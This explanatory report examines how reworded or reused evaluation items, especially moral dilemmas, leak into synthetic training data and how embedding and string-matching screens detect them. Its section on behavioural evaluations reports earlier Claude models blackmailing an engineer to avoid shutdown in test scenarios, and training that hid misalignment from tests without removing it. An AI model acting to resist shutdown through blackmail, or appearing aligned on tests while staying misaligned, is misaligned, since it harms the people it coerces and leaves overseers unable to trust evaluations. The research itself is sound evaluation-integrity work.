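# Screening synthetic training data for reworded or reused evaluation items with embeddings and model judges

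## What counts as leakage when an evaluation item is reworded or its scenario reused?

An evaluation of a language model is a set of questions or scenarios, called evaluation items, on which someone scores the model's answers. Most evaluations test coding, mathematics or factual knowledge. Some test values by giving the model moral dilemmas, often written by people, and recording what it recommends. Developers keep certain evaluations out of the training data so that these held-out evaluations can show how the model behaves in cases it did not train on. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, where the score alone cannot show that one reasoned through the questions and the other had prior access to the answer key.

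Researchers usually call this failure "contamination". *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any leakage of evaluation data into the training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats contamination as one form of leakage, a wider term for any feature of an evaluation that gives the model information it should not have.

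Both definitions cover the simple case, where a test question appears word for word in the training set. They give less guidance on synthetic training data, which is written by a language model. For example, a developer who wants a model to handle moral problems well may have another model write thousands of dilemmas with good answers. Some held-out items can still turn up in that set, reworded or with different characters, even though nobody copied them in. This report calls that semantic leakage.

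### How a generator reproduces items without copying them

The simplest route to leakage is memorization, where the generator saw the evaluation in its own training and reproduces parts of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence that models can do this. The study gave four public base models (not yet tuned for chat) a few solved examples and one test question from each of 20 standard public benchmarks, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then produced other test items that were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the reference solutions and in one case a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. The study counted only complete matches, so it doesn't measure how often the models produce altered items. None of the 20 benchmarks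 is a dedicated test of moral dilemmas, and the prompts closely imitated the test format, which a request for new training data might not.

Evaluation items can also leak through the seeds, the sample tasks that a developer gives the generator to show what is wanted. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote using self-instruct, a technique in which a model expands a small set of seed tasks. They found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of that test. We can't determine from this count whether they came from the seeds or the generator's memory.

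The same practice exists in work on values. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a prompt that showed GPT-4o five items from DailyDilemmas, a collection of moral dilemmas for evaluating models, and had it turn posts into dilemmas of the same format. That prompt was for building a test, but a developer who used it to make training data would be showing the generator five evaluation items.

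Finally, someone may deliberately request variations on an item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that synthetic data pipelines now often create reworded duplicates by design and at scale. A developer is unlikely to request variations on an item it is holding out, but developers also download datasets made by other people, who may have had no reason to avoid that item.

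### Degrees of reuse

The dilemma below and its variants, all invented, illustrate how far a training example can differ from an evaluation item and still count as a leak.

| Degree of reuse | What changes | The invented dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Nothing | A night nurse finds that a trusted colleague takes leftover painkillers for her own back pain. No patient goes without. He must decide whether to report her. |
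| Light rewording | The phrasing | On the late shift, a nurse discovers that a co-worker he relies on has been pocketing unused pain medication to ease her aching back. Every patient still gets a full dose. Should he turn her in? |
| Translation | The language | The same text in Spanish. |
| Changed names or numbers | A few particulars | A day nurse finds that a trusted colleague takes leftover sleeping tablets for her own insomnia. No patient goes without. He must decide whether to report her. |
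| Scenario-level reuse | People, place and objects | A museum guard learns that a friend on the staff takes discarded timber to mend her roof. The museum loses nothing by it. Does he tell the director? |
| Shared topic only | The conflict itself | A nurse must decide whether to tell a family that a colleague gave a wrong dose. |

The last row is a generic neighbour. It has the hospital, the nurse and the erring colleague but poses a different dilemma, so it does not count as leakage. The rows between the first and last are all semantic leakage, though researchers dispute some of them.

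Outside ethics, researchers have found every one of these degrees in real data or built it on purpose. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for duplicates of two coding benchmarks, MBPP (beginner-level Python tasks) and CodeForces (competition problems). They then had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by the form of duplication. Ordinary paraphrase within one language made up 9.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group, at 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, was problems with different statements but the same underlying algorithm. If synthetic dilemmas follow the same pattern, leaks like the museum guard would be more common than leaks like the reworded nurse. This inference from code could easily be wrong, because programming has a limited stock of standard algorithms that problem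 writers use independently.

One of these coding pairs is an example of the distant kind. The MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The training example asks for the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list of integers. The wording doesn't suggest a link, but replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into a case of the second.

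Spiesberger and colleagues produced a closer analogue to a reused scenario using MuSR, a benchmark of long narratives that includes murder mysteries. MuSR's makers generated each narrative from a logic tree, a diagram of the facts and inferences that lead to the answer. Spiesberger and colleagues had a model write new stories around these existing trees. In one version they left the tree unchanged. In others they replaced one branch, or every branch of a certain kind, but only where the change affected neither the answer nor the reasoning needed to reach it. Each new story therefore poses the same puzzle as the original, just as the story about the guard's timber poses the same problem as the one about the nurse.

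### Competing definitions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines leakage most narrowly, using "benchleaking" only when the test examples themselves enter training. It classes synthesising similar examples as "benchmaxxing", which means optimising toward a benchmark without seeing its test set. Its measurements accordingly do not count paraphrases.

Yang and colleagues use a broader definition. They count a "rephrased sample", a training example that has the same semantics as the test item but that existing checks struggle to detect, and they include translations. This covers the reworded and Spanish versions of the nurse item, but not clearly the museum guard, since a story about timber does not mean the same as a story about painkillers. They were unsure about the row in between. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, they found a test question about the ages of Emil, his father and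 his brother, and a training question about Diane, Alex and Allison with the same structure but different numbers. They left it to the field to debate whether that is contamination.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For example, one MBPP task asks whether two lists have an element in common, and a training example asks for a list of all their common elements. The pair counts because anyone who can solve the training example can also solve the test item. The relation only runs in that direction, so a training task that is easier than the test item and covers only part of it does not count. The Emil and Diane pair presumably would, since the same few steps solve both.

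*DCR* (2025), a method for quantifying contamination, takes the widest view. The semantic level of its four-level scheme covers content "semantically equivalent or closely related" to the benchmark. Formally, it requires a training text *d* and a benchmark text *b* with Sim(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ, where Sim is some measure of similarity in meaning and θ is a threshold fixed beforehand. Its example pairs a benchmark sentence that names Donald Trump as the 47th president with a training sentence that says Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. This definition is reasonable for factual recall, because the training sentence more or less reveals the benchmark fact, but it is much too wide for dilemmas. The story of the wrong dose is closely related to the nurse item by any ordinary standard, and so is most of what a generator would write about hospital staff. The formula also defines leakage by whatever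 similarity measure is in use, which leaves no separate standard for checking whether the measure is wrong.

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure. They call it direct if the item reached the training data in any form, including a paraphrase or translation, since holding the benchmark out would have prevented that. If only the general pattern of the items is well represented in training, holding it out would not have helped, and they call the contamination distributional. They put the findings of Spiesberger and colleagues in this second category. By this test, the museum guard scenario is a direct leak if the generator had the nurse item in its prompt and moved it to a museum. If the generator came up with the guard unaided, because small thefts by likeable colleagues are a stock theme, the leak is at most distributional,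 even if the resulting text is identical.

That distinction matters when a developer decides how to repair a pipeline, but comparing texts cannot reveal it. Screening needs a definition that someone can apply using only the two texts. The definitions from Yang and colleagues and from Spiesberger and colleagues both meet this requirement, but only the second covers scenario-level reuse.

### Adapting the definition to dilemmas

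The second definition depends on the word "solve", which doesn't fit the nurse dilemma. A Python function passes or fails its tests and a murder mystery has a culprit, but the dilemma has no comparable answer, so a model could not learn a procedure from the guard's story and apply it to the nurse's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,618 real dilemmas, each with a distribution of human judgments instead of an answer, and reports that models match people well only where people largely agree.

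A verdict and the grounds for it can carry over from a training example to an evaluation item. Ravaut and colleagues distinguish leaks of the input alone from leaks of the input together with its label, and the distinction applies well enough to dilemmas. A training example that only tells the guard's story leaks the problem. One that also explains why he should speak privately to his friend before going to the director supplies something that works as a label for the nurse's dilemma. So a functional test for dilemmas might be whether a reader who accepts the reasoning in the training example could reuse it for the evaluation item by replacing only the nouns.

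Four things would have to match for that to hold. This is a proposed standard, and no validation study exists yet.

- The conflict: which obligations or goods pull against each other. In both stories, loyalty to a trusted colleague pulls against the duty to report a breach of the rules.
- The stakes: who stands to gain or lose, and roughly how much. In both, the colleague meets a modest private need and would be in trouble if exposed.
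- The options: to report her or to keep quiet.
- The decisive detail: the fact that makes the case hard, such that changing it would change what many people say. Here, what she takes was surplus and nobody goes without it.

The wrong-dose story fails on the first point because the nurse weighs a family's claim to the truth against protecting a colleague. It also fails on the stakes, since a patient may have been harmed, and on the options.

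The last item on the list matters most and is the hardest to define. Suppose a training example repeats the nurse item word for word, except that one patient now spends the night in pain because the tablets are missing. The dilemma has nearly gone, because few people would hesitate to report her. This is not reuse under the four-part test, but a cautious developer might still want to see it. An example that resolves the altered case with the words "since a patient suffered, he must report her" gives a strong hint about the original, and the near-identical wording suggests that the example was generated from the item. It seems best to record such pairs separately, without classifying them as reuse or non-reuse.

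MuSR did not have this difficulty, because its logic trees specify which branches bear on the answer. A dilemma comes without a tree, so someone has to judge which facts are decisive. Changing a detail and checking whether a model's verdict moves may not identify the decisive facts, because irrelevant details can move it too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) inserted 60 emotionally charged but irrelevant images and narratives into existing moral benchmarks, and the models' judgments shifted by over 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios. Human judgments are a better guide, though psychologists have found that irrelevant influences affect them too. Two dilemmas on which people split 60 to 40 also need have nothing else in common, so a matching split can support a claim that two dilemmas are the same but cannot establish it.

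### String matching and how little it finds

Most developers never reach these questions because they check for leakage by comparing strings. They usually compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). According to the survey by Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 8 words for GPT-2, 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

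*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a current version of the check in detail. K2-Horizon is a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and its data pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

1. The tool splits each benchmark item into question, answer and, where there is one, an accompanying passage.
2. It cuts the question into overlapping runs of 8 tokens and stores them in an index that leads from each run back to its item.
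3. It goes through every training document and looks for a run that is in the index.
4. Where it finds one, it extends the match token by token in the document.
5. It scores the overlap. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones.
6. The team removes every document that scores 0.85 or higher.

The version of the invented dilemma with the day nurse and the sleeping tablets shares a run of eleven words with the original item ("No patient goes without. He must decide whether to report her"), so a search for 8-word runs finds it but a search for 13-word runs misses it. The light rewording and the museum guard version each share at most two consecutive words with the item ("that a"). The generic neighbour is the only harmless variant, but it shares four ("must decide whether to"), so ranking by longest shared run makes it look more suspicious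 than those two leaks.

Yang and colleagues tested detection methods on 200 pairs per comparison, half of them reworded test items and half random pairs, drawn from HumanEval and from three subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are real leaks) and recall (the share of real leaks that the method flags) into a number between 0 and 1. Matching on 10-grams scored between 0.816 and 1 on verbatim copies, and 0 on every set of rewordings and translations. The zeros somewhat overstate the weakness of 10-gram matching, because the pairs were built to escape checks of this kind. In the procedure the paper describes, a model rewords an item again whenever a check such as n-gram overlap still detects it.

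The duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in the Olmo 3 data are better evidence because nobody designed them to evade detection. The team reproduced published decontamination pipelines, added standard baselines, and counted how many confirmed duplicates each would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
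| Olmo 3, full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had already cleaned this data by string matching, so some duplicates that such methods catch were probably removed before the count. How much higher the figures would be on uncleaned data is unknown, but those for MBPP would have to rise a hundredfold to be adequate. No such count exists for a value evaluation, and there is little reason to expect a better result, because a programming task at least tends to keep its technical vocabulary when someone rewrites it, while every noun in a dilemma can be replaced.

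Model makers still rely on string matching. In the same study, Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what the makers of nine model releases disclosed about decontamination, and every method that the makers named compares strings. The report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check but does not describe it. The K2 Team scanned for items from benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. About 172,000 of those matches scored 0.95 or higher, so they were close to exact copies. The team states that the scan will not find a benchmark item that someone has paraphrased or translated.

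## Does training on reworded or reused items change evaluation results?

In 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model lightly reword the questions of a test, fine-tuned another model on the reworded version (trained the finished model further on this smaller dataset), and then gave it the original test. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after 16 passes through the reworded questions and answer options. On GSM8K it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. The original models had five worked examples in their prompts and the fine-tuned ones had none, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gain.

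Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU brought the same model's score to 80.9%. In programming, the gain depended more on the form of the duplicate. CodeLlama 13B, a version of Llama 2 for code, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval after training on reworded Python solutions, but only to 48.2% when the solutions were in C.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the effect of an accidental leak, because the models trained only on the reworded test. Yang and colleagues also tested each model on the same items whose rewordings it had trained on, so we can't tell from the results whether a model remembered particular answers or got better at the test as a whole.

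### New stories around old puzzles

Spiesberger and colleagues separated the two by splitting each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a step-by-step solution for each training item. The team also ran a related benchmark as a control to check whether any improvement carried over.

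Their most useful experiment here used the new stories built on the logic trees of MuSR's 250 murder mysteries. Each tree sets out the means, motive and opportunity of two suspects, and other suspicious facts. In the table, "new story" means the tree was unchanged, "one branch" means one suspicious fact changed, and "many branches" means everything about the innocent suspect changed. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and the control is True Detective, another set of mystery puzzles.

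| Training data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| One branch | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| Many branches | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |

On MuSR, the rewritten stories raised accuracy as much as exact copies did, within standard errors of two to three points. Accuracy rose just as much on unseen items as on seen ones, which memorized answers cannot explain. Olmo 3 seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle, or at least how its teacher solves it. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead of Opus 4.5, Olmo 3's accuracy reached only about 82%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's own score of 84%.

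Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning a gain that spreads across a benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that the gain doesn't reach related benchmarks is weaker than the evidence that it spreads within one. Olmo 3 scores about 28% on True Detective, the control, where guessing would give about 24%, so the control may be too hard for the model to show an improvement.

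This is the closest measured analogue of scenario-level reuse, because the items are prose narratives and the duplicates keep the problem but change the story. It still differs in two ways. Each new story contains the clues in the tree, whereas the guard and nurse scenarios share no particulars. The team also generated the stories with the prompt templates and worked examples used to make MuSR, so the duplicates share the benchmark's style as well as its logic. A guard story written in a different style by an unrelated generator might have less effect.

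### Smaller doses

In the experiments above, the model trained only on duplicates. To find a more natural proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues used their earlier search of the Olmo 3 data. For MBPP, 40% of the matches they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of training examples were real duplicates. That is about 4 duplicates of any given test item per 10,000 training examples.

They then applied this rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries. A second run used four exact copies of each mystery, and a clean run used neither. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data. The Qwen models are open models from Alibaba.

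| Model | Before | Clean | Rewritten | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on the rewritten mysteries added 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models. The Olmo result is the least reliable. After five passes, its clean and contaminated runs were indistinguishable on unseen items. The clean run then fell from 57.4% to 51.0% while the contaminated run improved. The gain is only 5 points when measured against the clean run's earlier score. The Qwen results don't have this problem because their clean runs kept improving.

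The two Qwen models scored 99.2% and 100% on the seen items after training on exact copies, and 73.6% and 77.6% after training on rewritten ones. Exact copies evidently let a model memorize the answers. Rewritten items allow less memorization, but they helped on unseen items at least about as much as exact copies did.

The dose may well be unrealistic for other evaluations. The rate of 4 in 10,000 per item comes from beginner-level Python tasks, which are common online. Because the team duplicated 125 items at once, mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Dose clearly matters for exact copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that small models trained from scratch scored higher on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, when their training data contained more copies of its test set. Nobody has estimated a natural rate for moral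 dilemmas. A generator with five evaluation items in its prompt could easily exceed 4 in 10,000, and one with no exposure to the evaluation could fall far below it.

### Benchmarks where reuse did less

ZebraLogic is a benchmark of grid puzzles in which a solver works out from a list of clues who lives where, drinks what and so on. Training on exact copies raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on seen items and 43.4% on unseen ones, but altered copies hardly helped. Rewording alone gave 39.2% and 36.2%, which is within the noise. Shuffling the clues and swapping the categories, so that colours became shapes, gave 36.0% and 36.8%. When Spiesberger and colleagues combined all three changes, accuracy fell to about 28% on both seen and unseen items.

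Swapping every category while keeping the logic is roughly the same change as turning the nurse into the museum guard, so this result counts against the one from MuSR. The team tentatively suggests that the changes add up until the puzzles and their worked solutions are too unlike the test. They also report that Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to the model. MuSR seems the better guide to dilemmas because both are stories, but with one narrative benchmark for the effect and one puzzle benchmark against it, the size of the effect on dilemmas is unknown.

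MBPP fell in between. Training on alternative solutions to its tasks raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.1% on seen items and to 53.6% on unseen ones, with standard errors of about 3.5 points. Accuracy on the control, HumanEval, also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some of the gain looks like a real improvement in Python.

### Near neighbours and data made to the same pattern

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on texts that resemble benchmark items without duplicating them also raises scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the existing non-duplicate training examples closest to the benchmark items by cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two texts are in a model's numerical representation). MuSR accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.6% with examples from one dataset but fell to 65.3% with examples from another. The MBPP score rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, and the ZebraLogic score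 fell to 22.9%. The researchers concluded that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains from duplicates.

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They compared training directly on a test set with training on "benchmark-adjacent" synthetic data, which does not contain the test. By their Inflation Score, the adjacent data could inflate scores as much as the test set itself. The Inflation Score measures how much the added data widens the gap between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and its accuracy on a held-out set that demands the same ability. For example, if a model scores 60% on both before the extra training, then 80% on the benchmark and 65% on the held-out set afterward, five points of the improvement are general and 15 are inflation.

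Closeness means different things in the two papers. Spiesberger and colleagues used the nearest text they could find in an existing corpus. For MuSR, the highest cosine similarity was around 0.4, and when they read the matches they found nothing like a MuSR problem. For ZebraLogic, the nearest non-duplicates were mostly grid puzzles far easier than the benchmark's own. Their null result therefore shows only that loosely related text is harmless. Thankaraj and colleagues studied synthetic data close enough to a benchmark to teach its particular shortcuts.

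The MuSR experiment supports Thankaraj and colleagues. Training on adjacent data, meaning other mysteries with the same pattern but different solutions, raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 20 points. None of the training stories duplicated an unseen mystery's logic tree.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) reports results that also point to the pattern in benchmarks for embedding models, which turn texts into the numerical representations mentioned above. Training on pairs of texts built with a benchmark's own recipe raised the score on two benchmarks, MELD and MathNet-Retrieve. On a third, SABER-Math, the planned attempt to raise the score failed, and only training on summaries written by a language model gave a small gain.

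To test what the models had learned, Thankaraj and colleagues wrote Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each GSM8K solution but changes the surface context. Models trained on the adjacent data did substantially worse on it, although the change in context should not matter to someone who understands the arithmetic. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a similar finding by Lo and Lo (2026) for coding tasks, where strong performance dropped sharply after slight changes to the requirements or the starting code.

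They also looked for ways to detect such data and found that gradient similarity worked better than embedding-based decontamination, though imperfectly. A gradient describes how a training example would change the model's weights, so two examples have similar gradients when the model would learn similar things from them. An embedding only reflects what a text is about. This may be why gradient similarity is better at finding data that teaches a benchmark's shortcuts without repeating its questions.

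A rise in score after training on synthetic data does not prove that test items leaked into the data. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) tested a synthetic corpus that had improved a model's GSM8K results. It split the corpus at a cosine similarity of 0.35 to the nearest GSM8K item and trained one model on each part. The learning curves were nearly identical, so the gain did not depend on resemblance to the test items.

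Light rewording and scenario-level reuse are both worth screening for, though the evidence is stronger for light rewording. A single example that resembles an evaluation item only in generic ways, such as the story of the wrong dose, probably does little harm. Thousands of examples built on an evaluation's pattern could do a lot of harm, and a screen that compares one pair at a time may not flag any of them.

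### Training data that resembles a behavioural evaluation

None of these experiments used a value evaluation. The closest evidence comes from developers who trained models on material resembling their own behavioural tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment. In fictional scenarios where a model acts on its own, earlier Claude models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of training scenarios with a structure similar to the test's, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant did not act unethically.

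Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced this only to 15%. The team then generated the responses with added instructions that made the assistant reason openly about its values, and removed the instructions before training. That reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

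This training did not reduce misalignment on the team's held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the audits.

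The team got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset that looked quite unlike the test. In that dataset, a user asks for advice about an ethically awkward situation and the assistant answers thoughtfully. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment. So a better score on a behavioural test can come from a real change in behaviour, and here the dataset further from the test produced that change. But which dataset is further away depends on the test. If the held-out evaluation consisted of human dilemmas like the nurse's, the advice data would be closer to it than the blackmail scenarios.

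### The answer attached to a leaked dilemma

A leaked math item usually comes with the right answer, so leakage raises the score, but a leaked dilemma can come with any answer. An experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows that which answer comes with the item matters, at least for questions about how an AI should act.

Tice and colleagues (2026) started with multiple-choice questions in which an AI has an opportunity to misbehave, and derived synthetic documents from them, including news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. This is close to reusing an evaluation item's scenario and varying the answer. OpenAI used this dataset to train two copies of a model the size of its o4-mini, one on 230,000 documents from the first set and the other on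 the same number from the second. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

On the questions the documents were based on, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored highest, the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs scored lowest, and the third scored in between. Tice and colleagues had found a larger gap in their own models, roughly 75% versus 60% aligned answers. OpenAI's gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the training documents, and it disappeared when the models were tested as autonomous agents.

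On most of the chat tests, however, the two sets of documents led to similar scores, and on one the model trained on documents about misbehaviour did better. Both models also did at least as well as the one trained without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whichever way the stories ended. Whether scores rise or fall seems to depend on the attached answer mainly when the evaluation is close to the leaked material.

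The responses also mattered a great deal in the Anthropic work, where the dilemmas evidently did little without good answers. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Training on data made without that step left the misalignment rate at 19%, while the full procedure brought it to about 1%.

Applying this to human moral dilemmas is an inference. If an evaluation measures agreement with a panel that mostly thinks the nurse should report his colleague, and the museum guard's story in the training data ends with a report to the director, a model that picks up the story's reasoning should agree with the panel more often. If the guard keeps quiet, agreement should fall, and the developer may conclude that training damaged the model's judgment when the model has only learned from one story. If many items leaked and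 their stories ended in different ways, individual answers could change while the average stayed the same, so a stable average score is weak evidence that a value evaluation is clean.

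## How does an embedding search find training examples close to an evaluation item?

A developer checking whether value evaluation items have leaked has to search the training data itself, because an average score can hold steady even when items leak. String matching finds few reworded items, so the usual next step is to compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a search can find a rewording that shares almost no phrases with the original.

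A basic search has five steps.

1. Split the training examples into chunks short enough for the embedding model.
2. Run every chunk and every evaluation item through the model, and store the resulting vectors (lists of numbers).
3. Normalise the vectors, which means dividing each by its own length so that all have length 1.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each evaluation item and each chunk.
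5. Keep either the *k* nearest chunks for each item or every chunk above a threshold. These are the candidate pairs.

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose, with three numbers in place of thousands, that the nurse item has the embedding (2, 1, 2), its light rewording (4, 4, 2) and a pancake recipe (1, 2, −2). The item's vector has length 3 and the rewording's has length 6. Their product is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, so their similarity is 16 / (3 × 6), or about 0.89. For the item and the recipe the product is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Normalising first gives the same results and leaves only multiplication and addition for the search itself.

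If the search returns the *k* nearest matches for every evaluation item, it produces *k* pairs to check even for an item that never leaked, and it misses some leaks of any item that leaked more than *k* times. In the Olmo 3 data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that the nearest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems, and that the nearest 100 matches included a duplicate for 75.9%. A threshold lets the number of candidates vary from item to item, but someone has to choose its value.

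### Why "similar" tends to mean "on the same topic"

Embedding models typically learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. During training, the model embeds a batch of pairs at once. For a question *q* with partner *d*⁺, a common training loss is

L = −log [ exp(cos(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(*q*, *d*)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the partner and the other passages in the batch, and τ is a small constant. The loss falls as the question moves closer to its own partner and away from the rest. Some of the pairs are themselves synthetic. NVIDIA, the chip maker, which also develops language models, describes having language models write queries for existing documents or produce whole question–answer pairs.

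Most of the other passages in a training batch are on different topics, so the model can often identify the matching passage by topic alone. Developers can add harder contrasts, such as passages on the right topic that don't answer the question. These teach finer distinctions, but not necessarily between one moral conflict and another. The intended uses of embedding models don't require that distinction either. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (Babakhin, Osmulski et al., 2025) lists web search, question answering and recommendation among these uses. Someone who searches the web for nurses who steal medication, for example, will be satisfied with any good page on that topic.

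Given how the models train, one would expect the story of the wrong dose to lie fairly close to the nurse item and the museum guard's story further away, although only the guard's story is a leak. The easy puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found nearest to ZebraLogic's items fit this pattern. Style can also mislead a search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two of NVIDIA's open language models, warns that embedding similarity "can be biased by style similarity". This is a particular problem for synthetic dilemmas, because one generator may write thousands of them in the same voice.

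### Which text to embed

A training example for a chat model usually has a prompt and a response. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA reduced each example to its problem statement, because a benchmark question could leak into that part, and removed templates that recur across a dataset. If every synthetic dilemma opens with the same request to weigh all sides, that request makes the examples look more similar to each other and to any evaluation item with a similar opening.

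*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also compares prompts with prompts, but it uses n-grams instead of embeddings. Its tests cover writing and instruction following, which, like dilemmas, often have no single right answer. Unless two prompts are exact copies, they must share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named entity, to count as a match. Prompts that only request the same kind of writing as a test prompt therefore stay in the training set. The same rule would miss the museum guard example, because scenario-level reuse changes those details.

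Searching prompts alone misses any dilemma that appears only in a response, such as when a user asks for an example of loyalty conflicting with honesty and the assistant tells the nurse's story. Embedding the prompt and response together covers this case, but it mixes the dilemma with paragraphs of advice that the evaluation item lacks. A developer can avoid this trade-off by embedding the prompt and response separately, but this produces more vectors to store and compare.

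The text embedded for an evaluation item also needs to include any passage the question depends on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, mentions that an early version of the team's string-matching tool mishandled DROP, a reading test, because its items are short questions about a passage. Many dilemmas likewise consist of a story followed by a short question. A screen that embedded only the question field would search for "Should he turn her in?" without the story.

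### Long texts dilute a dilemma

An embedding model turns a chunk of any length into a single vector, so the vector for a long conversation represents a short dilemma together with all the text around it. As a simplified example, suppose a chunk has *n* parts, one of them an exact copy of the evaluation item and the rest unrelated to it and to each other. Suppose also that the parts' embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the chunk's embedding is their average. The sum of these vectors has length √*n* and its dot product with the item's vector is 1, so the cosine similarity between the chunk and the item is 1/√*n*. An exact copy therefore scores 0.5 in a chunk of four parts and 0.25 in a chunk of 16.

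Actual similarities will differ from these because real models don't simply average, and the parts of a conversation are rarely unrelated. But the direction of the effect is a good reason to use short chunks. A short chunk may split a dilemma, separating the nurse's discovery from the fact that no patient goes without. Overlapping chunks reduce that risk. NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 compares parts of the two texts by embedding and separately counts how many of the question's n-grams appear anywhere in the training example. Surrounding text doesn't lower that count, so the count can still reveal a verbatim copy inside a long document.

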